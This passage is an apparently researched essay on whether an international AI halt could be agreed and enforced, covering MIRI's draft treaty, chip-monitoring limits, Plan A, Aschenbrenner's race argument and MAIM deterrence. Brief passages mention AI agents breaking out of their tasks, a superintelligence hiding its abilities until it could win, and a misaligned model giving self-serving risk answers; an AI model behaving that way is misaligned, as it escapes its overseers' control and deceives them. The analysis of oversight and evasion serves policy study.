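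Secret projects become easier as algorithms improve. *The Closing Window* points out that developers could train dangerous models with less and less compute, so regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and clusters too small for anyone to monitor would eventually be enough. The eight H100 chips that Yudkowsky and Soares would leave unmonitored would need about 40 years to perform 10²⁵ operations. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, those chips could produce an equally capable model in a one-year run after about three years and four months, or after about 19 months if it falls tenfold a year. If research restrictions held the improvement to 1.6-fold a year, it would take nearly eight years.

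Growing compute also makes it faster to break an agreement. In Gan's calculation for two countries that have both paused, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen position if it started right away, 8.6 months if it started after a year, and 5.7 months if it started after two, because both countries continue to accumulate chips. This is another effect of the overhang, and limiting chips as well as training would reduce it.

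The participants disagreed about how much an imperfect ban achieves. Gerald Monroe thought the spread of nuclear weapons to many countries showed that a pause was impossible. Manheim replied that fewer countries had built the weapons than would have without treaties, and that bans on human cloning and on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer had largely worked. Belrose had already argued that such comparisons are weak, because AGI would be worth far more to a country that broke the rules than chemical weapons ever were. Alexander added that doubts about a treaty are no reason not to negotiate, because countries can wait to sign until enough others agree. These arguments are untested, since no country has paused. Whether rivals would cheat depends largely on what inspectors could detect.

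### The power to enforce a halt

Another objection is that even a successful pause would require surveillance to prevent secret projects, and the cheaper it is to train a dangerous model, the closer that surveillance must be. Belrose thought that enforcing a worldwide moratorium would require a global government, which would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. She counts such tyranny as an existential catastrophe in its own right.

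Matthew Barnett, another participant, argued that a pause might be hard to end. Governments temporarily stopped testing nuclear weapons above ground and later made the ban permanent, and regulators made nuclear power stations so hard to build that construction in the United States almost ceased. Barnett expected a long pause on AI either to collapse, releasing the overhang, or to need ever more draconian international pressure. Alexander thought any pause would probably be temporary too. A forecasting tool he used predicted transformative AI around 2040, and the most drastic compute limits he could enter delayed it only to 2070. After that, governments would have to restrict ordinary computers or accept that AI was coming.

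But he called the fear of a world dictatorship silly. Treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or don't follow them, and he expected people who dislike AI to stop supporting a ban once it interfered with their laptops. Manheim pointed out that no arms treaty had led to a global tyranny. Barnett answered that this ban, unlike most, could not allow exceptions, because a ban in the United States achieves little if someone can train the same AI in Switzerland.

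Belrose argues that a pause will either fail to stop everyone or need a tyrant to enforce it, but there are options in between. Governments have limited nuclear weapons for decades by inspecting a fairly small number of sites. Inspections could also work for AI as long as dangerous training needs large data centers, which are hard to hide, but not if algorithms improve until small clusters are enough. The risk of concentrating power is therefore a weak objection to a pause of a few years but a strong one to a permanent halt. An indefinite ban on superintelligence would eventually face the same problem, even though it would leave other AI development free at first.

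Answering the earlier objections makes this one stronger. A government can prevent an overhang by limiting chips and research, and can prevent secret projects by monitoring small clusters, but each measure gives it more control over ordinary life. For example, Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Soares added monitoring of small clusters and limits on publishing research to the demands in his 2023 op-ed. No government has adopted any of this, so Belrose's fear is untested, but she was right that a long halt requires more control than the 2023 letter suggested.

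Going ahead with AI development would also concentrate power. Quintin Pope, who also took part in 2023, considered this the biggest threat from AI, because dictators and corporations could replace people who might refuse orders with obedient machines. He opposed rules that would leave AI to a few large, supposedly safer companies and wanted rules that would help small laboratories catch up. Someone who shares Pope's worry has reason to oppose both a global enforcement agency and an unrestricted race.

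A permanent halt would carry another risk. Alexander estimated about a 20% chance that AI would destroy the world, but a more than 50% chance that without AI, civilization would be destroyed or in steep decline within a century, perhaps because of engineered diseases. He still favored short, carefully designed pauses, which he thought could make AI much safer without adding much to those other dangers.

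### An off switch without a long halt

Peter McCluskey, an investor who agrees with much of MIRI's account of the danger, repeated some of these objections two years later. In *Comments on MIRI’s The Problem* (Bayesian Investor, 2025), he calls an off switch the most urgent policy task but opposes a long halt, which he considers expensive and risky. He warns that a halt could lead to a black market in AI built without safety constraints, and that development could resume faster and less carefully than if it had continued cautiously. He states both points briefly and without numbers.

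McCluskey sees no need for a long halt because he is more hopeful about alignment than MIRI is. He is about 70% confident that researchers already have the basic ideas, and that much of the remaining work is to tell the good ones from the bad and combine them. He doubts that another decade of research would produce insights nobody could find sooner. He has little confidence that companies will use the existing ideas, so he wants governments to prepare to slow or stop part of AI development for several years. They would restrict systems that pursue goals on their own and exempt tools that do short, limited tasks.

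He expects a halt to become easier to obtain as AI approaches human level, partly because voters who now dismiss AI progress as hype will see what AI can do. He gave an 85% chance that an AI able to convince most voters that AI was a bigger concern than nuclear weapons would exist before one able to conquer the world. Calls for restraint multiplied in 2026 after AI agents began breaking out of their tasks, which modestly supports his view. MIRI thinks a superintelligence would hide its abilities until it could win, in which case the most persuasive evidence might never appear.

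McCluskey also proposed that companies regularly ask their best models how risky it would be to build the next one. A model that understood the danger might warn against a successor even if it did not care about people, because the successor might not share the current model's goals. Asking would take almost no effort, but a misaligned model could equally give whatever answer served its own aims, so developers would need other evidence.

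His plan leaves little room for delay. He thinks governments are more likely to stop AI "just in the nick of time than too early", and a last-minute stop would require an off switch that already works.

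## Whether an international halt could be agreed and enforced

McCluskey wants governments to build an off switch and use it late, while MIRI wants them to use it as soon as possible. Either plan would work only if governments signed an agreement to halt, inspectors could detect cheating, and the agreement lasted long enough for alignment research to catch up.

MIRI's technical governance team has worked out detection in the most detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty article by article and explains the reasons for each rule. The team calls its numbers best guesses and admits that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt the treaty.

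### The draft treaty

Under the draft, countries would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the limit in the Sanders–Casar bill. DeepSeek's V3, trained in 2024, used about three times the draft's limit. Anyone planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would have to submit the code, the data and an estimate of the compute. The run could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had checked that it used only methods on a permitted list and had both approved it in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit compute and set the ceiling low.

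The limit on further training of existing models is 10²³ operations. With inspectors present, a laboratory could use the full amount to train a GPT-4-sized model further to write letters for hospitals.

The scheme would also require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a facility that its government had declared. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. They would update the register every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and count a broken chip as working until someone certified its destruction. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models.

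Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, which is easier because so few companies are involved in making them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes the machines that print them. Two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need.

Once the chips are in known places, inspectors have to find out what they are being used for. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. If the cables between them are slow enough, the chips can answer users' questions but can't train a large model. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power and heat, and rerun some of an operator's declared jobs to check that the declarations were true. If no method gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

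The draft also restricts research, so that better methods don't undo the limit on compute. Countries would ban or monitor work on better general training methods, on training spread over many sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked, and place American and Chinese auditors in high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and think frontier development depends on a few hundred of them.

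Under the proposed treaty, a country accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Other members could ask for a challenge inspection, which would give inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. If diplomacy and sanctions failed, members could sabotage, seize or bomb the chips, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. This is Yudkowsky's 2023 airstrike proposal written as a treaty article. It adds that an attacking country would have to announce its purpose and what would make it stop, and could not use the attack to take territory or change a government.

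A serious weakness of the inspection rules is that the United States or China could block an inspection of its own secret site. The two countries would at first be the only members of the Executive Council, and both would have to approve a challenge inspection. Scher and colleagues modeled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. The veto might not ruin the treaty, because each country would still have its own spies and satellites and a refusal would look suspicious. But the two countries most able to build a superintelligence would face the weakest inspections.

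### What inspectors could miss

The appendix on finding chips compares how easily authorities could locate clusters of different sizes and how quickly each could break the rules:

| Cluster, in H100s | How hard to find | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Target for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
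| 1,000 | Unclear | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | Difficult | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | Challenging | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | No attempt | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

Large clusters are easy to find because they use so much electricity. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need seven megawatts, plus a substation and cooling equipment that satellites can see. Sixteen draw about 11 kilowatts, about as much as four or five electric ovens. To find small clusters, authorities would have to rely on sales records, informers, sting operations and payments to owners who hand in their chips. Scher and colleagues would give governments 120 days to register every cluster, but their schedule allows two years for the smallest, which is about how long sixteen chips would need to reach the banned amount of training compute.

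Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so some chips are already hidden. If someone put 100,000 of them in one building, they could repeat GPT-4's training in two to three days, but the building would be easy to find. Groups of 100 chips would be hard to find, but each would need more than six years to do the same. A cheat would therefore have to choose between speed and secrecy, unless scattered groups could work together well.

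Developers can't yet train frontier models on scattered machines. The largest such training run reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, and even that run used AI chips. The post quotes an estimate that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which no government could enlist in secret. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, contributed to the plan it defends, but the point doesn't depend on the exact figures. Slow internet connections are an obstacle to training on scattered machines, and the draft would ban the research most likely to remove it.

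Better algorithms are a bigger threat to the scheme. Scher and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. After three years of that, regulators would have to cut the ceiling from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²² operations to hold ability constant, and 16 unmonitored chips could reach the new ceiling in 27 days. If the research ban slowed the improvement to 1.6-fold a year, the ceiling could stay higher, and the same chips would need about six months to reach it. A single invention could reduce the compute needed much faster. The Transformer alone cut it about sevenfold.

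Detecting illegal chips therefore depends on the research ban, which is much harder to verify. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services would notice a large secret effort, but that a few people with ordinary computers could look for a new kind of AI unnoticed. Whistleblowers might help, and the draft offers them and their families asylum.

The draft treaty is also getting out of date. Scher and colleagues wrote it for the models of 2025, which they thought could do little to advance AI research on their own. They warned that once a model could automate much of that research, inspectors would have to control how people use existing models, which is harder than stopping anyone from training new ones. The share of Anthropic's research that AI was already doing by August 2026 suggests that this problem has arrived or is close. A data center with slow cables could appear to serve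 customers while running thousands of automated researchers. These researchers would still need chips for experiments, but the chips that the draft leaves unmonitored might be enough for small ones.

Inspectors could therefore probably catch a large illegal training run. They would be much less likely to catch a small research group or the misuse of a model that people already have. This would be substantial enforcement for someone who wants to stop the next tenfold increase in training, but not enough for someone who thinks one undetected breakthrough would kill everyone.

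### Four ways governments could respond

Governments also have to prefer a halt to the alternatives. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare four courses that events could take, and rate the risks of each:

| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or other bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Countries build the means to stop AI together, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
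| US national project | The US government races to build superintelligence and control everyone else's AI | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | Companies carry on with little government involvement | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Countries keep one another's AI weak by threatening to damage it | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are judgments, and they favor the halt because they are for a halt that has already succeeded. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" among its disadvantages but do not factor this into the risk columns. A government choosing a policy would also have to consider that an attempted halt could fail and lead to one of the other three scenarios. The low rating for war is also generous, since the plan's last resort is bombing data centers.

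Barnett and Scher leave open whether America would halt first and use its lead to negotiate, all countries would stop at once, or America would make other countries stop before it did. In the draft treaty, Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. If both countries stopped and did nothing about anyone else, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

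### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, which had earlier written the scenario *AI 2027*, published a less demanding proposal, *AI 2040*. It tells the story of a deal between the American and Chinese governments, called Plan A, that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* presents the deal as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes co-author Thomas Larsen as wanting development to take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of one year.

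Plan A is a slowdown, and a fast one by any ordinary standard. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, the economy in the scenario roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. The two governments ban runaway loops of AI improving AI and spend the extra time on alignment. They also differ from MIRI on how to slow down:

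| | MIRI's draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Nothing above 10²⁴ operations | Continues under joint rules |
| Number of chips | Production may face limits | Grows a great deal |
| Algorithms | Ban on research that advances general AI | Slower progress, with the ideas made public |
| Superintelligence | When there is strong evidence that it is safe, possibly after decades | 2040 |

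A slowdown in which the number of chips keeps growing can tolerate more undetected cheating than a complete halt, because cheating is less rewarding when legal projects have far more chips. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and about half of them do AI research. A secret project with about 500,000 would have half a percent of the research total and would fall far behind the legal projects. Under MIRI's treaty, the same 500,000 chips in one place would pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about half an hour, and the project could soon be ahead of everyone because all the others have stopped.

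Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* includes an estimate that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. That would be a very good result for Plan A, but the remaining 1.5% would be 150,000 of every ten million chips, which would worry anyone trying to enforce a total halt.

*AI 2040* proposes slowing algorithmic progress without making new ideas secret, which some readers disputed. One wanted criminal penalties for sharing advances in machine learning, as there are for sharing nuclear secrets. Kokotajlo replied that this would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI was. Another reader asked what would happen if American and Chinese officials shared a secret way to build superintelligence cheaply. Each government could then build one without the other knowing, so the deal would hold only if both feared the technology enough not to. MIRI's treaty would have the same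 problem, since people would still know what they had discovered before research was banned.

The authors included Plan S, a longer and more complete stop, as a fallback for governments willing to go further. Kokotajlo told a reader that it was a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A". In *Executive summary*, hardlyworking1 explains that the authors mainly prefer Plan A because they expect a full, permanent pause to collapse. A reader who wanted to gain more than 25 years favored using the time to enhance human intelligence, as Soares does. Kokotajlo thought raising most people's intelligence would be very unlikely even in 60 years.

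### Who would gain from a deal

Even if inspectors could see everything, the United States and China would still have to agree on which of them came out ahead. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A attracts China by giving it access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up, and eventually a place near the frontier. The United States would find those concessions the hardest to accept. If the deal instead preserved a large American lead, China would see it as a way of holding China back.

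This objection is stronger than the technical ones, and it also applies to MIRI's treaty. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". The leader gives up more than the follower under an equal ceiling on training, and the United States is far ahead of China in compute. By contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union already had roughly similar arsenals when they agreed in 1991 to equal ceilings of 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads.

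But a lead is worth less to a government that expects to lose control of whatever it builds. If American leaders came to believe that the first superintelligence would kill their own citizens, they would give up little by conceding the race. Both proposals therefore depend on leaders becoming much more worried than they are now. Leaders who thought the risk was only 10% might still accept it rather than give up their lead to reduce it.

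Another essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that Plan A is only half a deal, because it describes how governments would see one another's computing power but not how they would make decisions together. MIRI's draft does include a decision procedure. The technical body's director-general can lower a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China approve it. Scher and colleagues favor requiring consensus because it keeps the rules from being relaxed under short-term pressure. But it also makes the rules hard to tighten. If algorithms improve despite the ban, regulators would have to keep lowering the limits, and either country could block a lasting reduction.

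### Nuclear, biological and ozone treaties

Scher and colleagues found a precedent for almost every article of their treaty, but they note that a precedent shows only that countries can adopt a measure, not that it will work for AI. Barnett and Scher add that no comparison is perfect, partly because AI is worth more than the technologies countries have banned before, as Belrose also argues.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons is the closest model for inspections. It has 191 members, and the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 facilities using about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. The treaty has probably kept the number of nuclear powers down. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built weapons, and North Korea left and built them too. The world has survived these four additional nuclear powers, but MIRI thinks it would not survive one unaligned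 superintelligence. A treaty with a similar record could still be useful if it only had to delay the technology by ten years.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five countries that already had the bomb keep it, while an AI halt would require the strongest countries to give up the most. Direct agreements between Washington and Moscow are a closer precedent, because the two rivals accepted limits on themselves and let each other's inspectors in. Those agreements mostly limited things that could be counted. The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions, partly because they were hard to detect. A similar AI treaty would cover large data centers first and leave research alone, which would allow the algorithmic progress that worries MIRI.

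The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 goes further and bans the development of a whole class of weapons, so it resembles a ban on superintelligence. But it has no inspectorate, because countries were more willing to give up the weapons than to accept inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons program for about two decades. Many governments also thought biological weapons had little military use, whereas they expect a great deal from AI.

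The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the most successful of the three. A few companies made the chemicals, as a few companies now make AI chips, and industry could switch to substitutes. Scientists could also detect cheating by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018 they found that emissions of one banned chemical were rising again, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. This method would not work for AI, because a secret training run leaves no trace in the atmosphere. Narrow AI for medicine or driving could be a partial substitute for more general systems, but companies racing to build superintelligence do not see it as one.

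Scher and colleagues also mention the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, which countries adopted before the weapons were in wide use. The ban shows that governments can act before a disaster. But armies gave up very little, and a country that broke the ban would not have gained control of the world.

### How long a halt would hold

MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades, so it needs a treaty more reliable than most. A treaty with a 95% chance of surviving each year has a 60% chance of lasting ten years and a 36% chance of lasting 20. With a 98% chance each year, it would have a 67% chance of lasting 20. The 1922 naval treaty made the great powers scrap dozens of warships, but Japan abandoned it after 14 years. The 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles had no end date, but the United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating.

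*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, argues that people worry too much about secret projects compared with the risk that the deal breaks down. If it did, both countries would have huge stocks of chips and a reason to use them quickly. The paper suggests preparing for this with "mutually assured compute destruction", an advance arrangement under which a collapse of the deal would also destroy or disable the chips. This would limit the compute overhang that worried Belrose, but it would also give each government the power to wreck the other's economy, and neither has shown any interest in such an arrangement.

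Under MIRI's draft, a country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to hand over or destroy its large clusters first and would still face attack if it tried to build superintelligence. That threat is credible against a small country. If the United States or China withdrew and kept its chips, the other could only impose sanctions or risk a war between nuclear powers. Scher and colleagues mention stronger arrangements that they left out of the draft, such as switches that let each country permanently shut off the other's clusters, or keeping the main data centers in third countries.

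*Plan A by AI 2040* takes a more hopeful view, suggesting that a deal could become more stable with time because AI would help enforce it and reliable lie detection could let leaders check one another's promises. If that is right, the first few years would be the most dangerous. But secret algorithms would probably also improve over the same years, and nobody yet has a lie detector that a suspicious government would trust with its survival.

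### The politics of 2026

The Sanders–Casar bill, the strongest proposal before Congress, has very little chance of becoming law soon. It was introduced less than four months before the two-year congressional term ends in January 2027, and it will lapse if Congress has not passed it by then. A new version would need either the signature of a president who has rejected even pacing or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. Casar's narrower bill against recursive self-improvement might do better, but it would not stop the rest of frontier development.

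In late September, Trump and six AI companies signed the Accord on Super Intelligence, a safety agreement, at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary and covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that it creates no binding rules, although *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force. The companies did not promise to stop anything, but audits would be useful to a government that later wanted a halt.

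The United States and China moved a little closer that autumn. After a summit in September, the US government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. When Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and the Chinese government said in its account that AI should remain under human control. Neither government mentioned inspections or a limit on training.

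Scher and colleagues outline six stages leading to their treaty. The first includes a joint declaration by the two leaders on responsible AI and a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or banks. The second includes secure communication between the two governments, so the incident channel is real progress under their plan, but limits on training come only at the fourth. In the Cold War, Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and did not agree to limit their missiles until 1972. Few people who fear a superintelligence by 2030 think there is time for a similar nine-year delay.

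### What the polls measure

Opinion polls show much more support for a halt than votes in Congress do, though the results depend heavily on the question asked. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, a combined 64% thought either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute was campaigning for a prohibition at the time.

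In a Gallup poll from spring 2025, about 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, and 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. This is strong support for regulation, but Amodei's proposals would satisfy the 80% just as well as MIRI's would.

Neither question described what an enforceable halt would involve, such as Chinese inspectors in American data centers, limits on research, or the possibility of airstrikes. Support would probably fall if the questions mentioned these measures, though it might rise after a serious accident. American voters can't settle the matter alone, because the Chinese government does not depend on elections.

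### What would change people's minds

Both advocates and skeptics can find support in the events of 2026. *Plan A by AI 2040* says, with low confidence, that warning events are roughly on track to frighten governments into a deal. A skeptic can answer that the attack on Hugging Face in July was a serious warning, yet the White House responded two months later with a voluntary accord.

People who believe a halt is possible would count small steps as evidence, because arms control has usually started with such steps. Exchanging data center locations would count, as would a joint statement that names a limit. A working inspection system would also remove one of Amodei's objections to a pause.

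Skeptics like Friedman would want to see a government accept a real loss. The clearest example would be the United States or China letting the other's inspectors into one of its leading data centers, or cancelling a training run it expected to put it ahead. Skeptics would learn very little from a treaty signed only by countries without frontier laboratories, or from an agreement that let both sides carry on as planned.

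Some of the technical disagreement could be settled now without a treaty. Scher and colleagues recommend that governments fund trials of verification methods, and they do not know whether authorities could find a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips. Each government could hide one on its own territory, record its location under seal, and let a team from another country look for it. If the teams kept finding the clusters within the ten days that the draft allows, skeptics would have to rely on the political objections, but if they kept failing, MIRI would need a different treaty.

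## Racing and deterrence as the answer to the same risk

Leopold Aschenbrenner spent a year on OpenAI's Superalignment team, working on how to control an AI much smarter than its makers. He left believing that superintelligence was a few years away, that nobody yet knew how to control it, and that failure could be catastrophic. But in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a book-length series of essays, he argues that the United States must build it first. He thinks a dictatorship with superintelligence is more dangerous than a misaligned superintelligence, and that only a country well ahead of its rivals can take the time to be careful.

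### Aschenbrenner's timetable

He compared GPT-2's abilities to a preschooler's and those of GPT-4, four years later, to a smart high-school student's. He estimated that training compute was growing about threefold a year and that better algorithms were adding another threefold gain, which together made training about ten times as effective each year. He expected another jump of the same size by 2027, which he thought made artificial general intelligence by then "strikingly plausible". Hundreds of millions of copies could then automate AI research and fit a decade of algorithmic progress, a 100,000-fold gain at his estimated rate, into a year or less. He expected this to be underway by 2028 or 2029 and to produce superintelligence by 2030.

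Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that Aschenbrenner's forecast rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. The forecast looks better now. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, mostly because AI is helping with the research, which is the early part of what Aschenbrenner described.

Aschenbrenner's case for racing depends on how much power a lead in superintelligence would bring. In the 1991 Gulf War, a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced than Iraq's destroyed over 3,000 tanks and lost 31. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, because AI researchers would develop decades' worth of military technology in that time. Such a lead might even defeat a nuclear deterrent, if new sensors could find submarines and swarms of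 tiny drones could disable missiles before launch. He also argues that a dictator with loyal robot police would not have to fear a coup or an uprising, so the dictatorship might never end.

He did not think America's lead was safe. China could build power stations much faster, and had shown that it could make good enough chips. American companies had better algorithms, but guarded them so badly that he expected China to steal them. He was probably too worried about chips, at least so far, since the United States has about nine times as much AI compute. China has nevertheless kept its models within months of the American ones.

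### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner is optimistic about alignment, though he accepts that training on human ratings will fail once people can no longer judge the work. In *Superalignment*, he proposes to "muddle through" by using improved versions of current methods to align systems that are only somewhat smarter than people. Those systems would then do the research needed to align the next ones. This is close to the plan that Christiano defended against Yudkowsky in 2022, and MIRI's objection to that plan applies here too. Aschenbrenner concedes that alignment research may be harder to automate than capabilities research because it has fewer reliable measures.

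Aschenbrenner's plan relies on America's lead to provide time at the most dangerous moment. He imagines delaying for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or moving a large share of computing power to alignment. A country with a two-year lead could do this, but one with a two-month lead would have "no margin at all for safety". His plan therefore includes a pause, which America would take alone, late, and only while it stayed ahead. Belrose had warned that such a pause would let careless developers take the lead. Aschenbrenner shares this fear, so he wants a bigger lead first.

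But the lead in 2026 is far less than two years. Scher and colleagues thought a Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause, which would leave no margin for the one delay Aschenbrenner gave as an example. A longer delay would need a larger lead, which America could get only by going faster.

In *The Project*, he predicts that the government will take over the work. By 2027 or 2028, the leading companies would "voluntarily" merge into a national effort, with trillions of dollars from Congress and a few hundred researchers in a secure location. A single project could decide to slow down without losing to a domestic rival. Allies would join as Britain joined the atomic bomb project, and other countries would get a share of the benefits if they promised not to build their own. Once it was clear that America would win, it would offer China a similar deal and promise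 not to interfere in its affairs. He calls all this a prediction more than a recommendation, and isn't confident that the government would do the job well. No such merger has happened, and the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 was voluntary and left them competing.

Aschenbrenner wants to win the race because a lead of a few months could be decisive, and he rejects a treaty for much the same reason. With so much at stake, each side would gain enormously by cheating and would fear that the other was about to. He contrasts this with the arms agreements of the 1980s, which left both superpowers with thousands of warheads, so a secret crash program could not have changed much. He likens an agreement to have no superintelligence to an agreement to have no nuclear weapons, under which the first country to build a few would dominate the rest.

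This is a strong argument against a treaty without inspections. It is weaker against a treaty like MIRI's draft, which would cap training far below the frontier so that anyone who cheated would still have a long way to go. The forum essay *Against Aschenbrenner* criticizes him for never properly considering a pause and for being too pessimistic about cooperation. It draws on research into securitization, the process by which leaders come to treat an issue as a matter of national survival. Great powers that put their own security first have tended to fail against threats to everyone, and the essay argues that Aschenbrenner's story encourages them to take this approach. He would presumably reply that governments will treat AI as a matter of national survival whether or not he tells them to.

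He also noted in a footnote that a country about to fall permanently behind would have a strong incentive to disable its rival's computers while it still could.

### How deterrence would work

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes a whole policy out of that incentive. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who organized the 2023 extinction statement; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that discourages nuclear war. It runs as follows:

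1. A state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it or lose control. As the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* explains, the first outcome endangers its rivals and the second endangers everyone.
2. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project before it succeeds, whichever outcome they expect.
3. They have the means. The data centers are too large and hot to hide underground easily, the laboratories have poor security, and only a few suppliers make the chips.
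4. They can start gently, by spying and by quietly corrupting a training run, then attack the power or cooling by computer, and in the last resort bomb the site.
5. A government that expects all this has little to gain from a bid for dominance, so it doesn't make one.

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that states should sabotage a rival's attempt at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no people involved, but leave ordinary AI services alone. To keep the threat of sabotage from causing a war by accident, they want states to tell one another in advance how they would respond to particular provocations, build large data centers far from cities, and allow inspections.

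Deterrence covers rival states. The strategy's other two parts, nonproliferation and competitiveness, address terrorists and ordinary competition. Nonproliferation means tracking advanced chips much as governments track nuclear material, protecting model weights from theft, and building safeguards into the models the public uses. Competitiveness means using AI in the economy and the armed forces, and making more chips at home because a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply.

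That last part sounds like Aschenbrenner, but the strategy opposes his main proposal, a national superintelligence project, because it would be impossible to hide and rivals would treat it as an attempt to dominate them. Aschenbrenner also wants laboratories that no foreign government can penetrate, while MAIM works only if foreign governments can still sabotage them. Hendrycks would secure laboratories well enough to keep out terrorists, but not so well as to alarm a rival. He would eventually allow people to develop superintelligence slowly and under supervision.

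The strategy also rejects a voluntary moratorium. Armed forces want some of the abilities that would trigger one, such as hacking, and without a way to punish cheating, each side would suspect the other and continue development. Hendrycks differs from MIRI mainly in expecting the threat of force to come before any treaty, whereas MIRI makes it part of one. The difference does not come from a greater tolerance for risk. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which he co-wrote, would accept fast development only if the danger were negligible. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation", because governments that could already stop each other would have a way to enforce an agreement.

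### Seeing the moment to strike

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that Yudkowsky's airstrike proposal and MAIM both assume outsiders can detect some stage of AI progress early enough for an attack to prevent superintelligence. David Abecassis, who later co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, doubts that a recursion is such a stage, because it might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if it turned out to be faster.

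The answer is reasonable, but a nominal year of warning can leave much less time to act. Spies would have to notice the recursion, analysts would have to convince a president, and the president would have to choose an attack that could start a war. If that took three months, a year-long recursion would still leave plenty of time, but a ten-week one would leave none.

A red line also has to mean the same thing to both sides. Hendrycks and Khoja define a recursion as "fully autonomous" research, distinct from research that AI merely assists, but they think the line need not be exact. American generals have hinted that a bad enough cyberattack on the power grid could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how bad it would have to be. Ambiguity works better as a deterrent when the act itself is obvious, as a blackout is. By contrast, outsiders know how much of Anthropic's research its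 AI systems do only because the company publishes the figure, and satellites can't show whether a person approved each stage, as the British draft bill requires.

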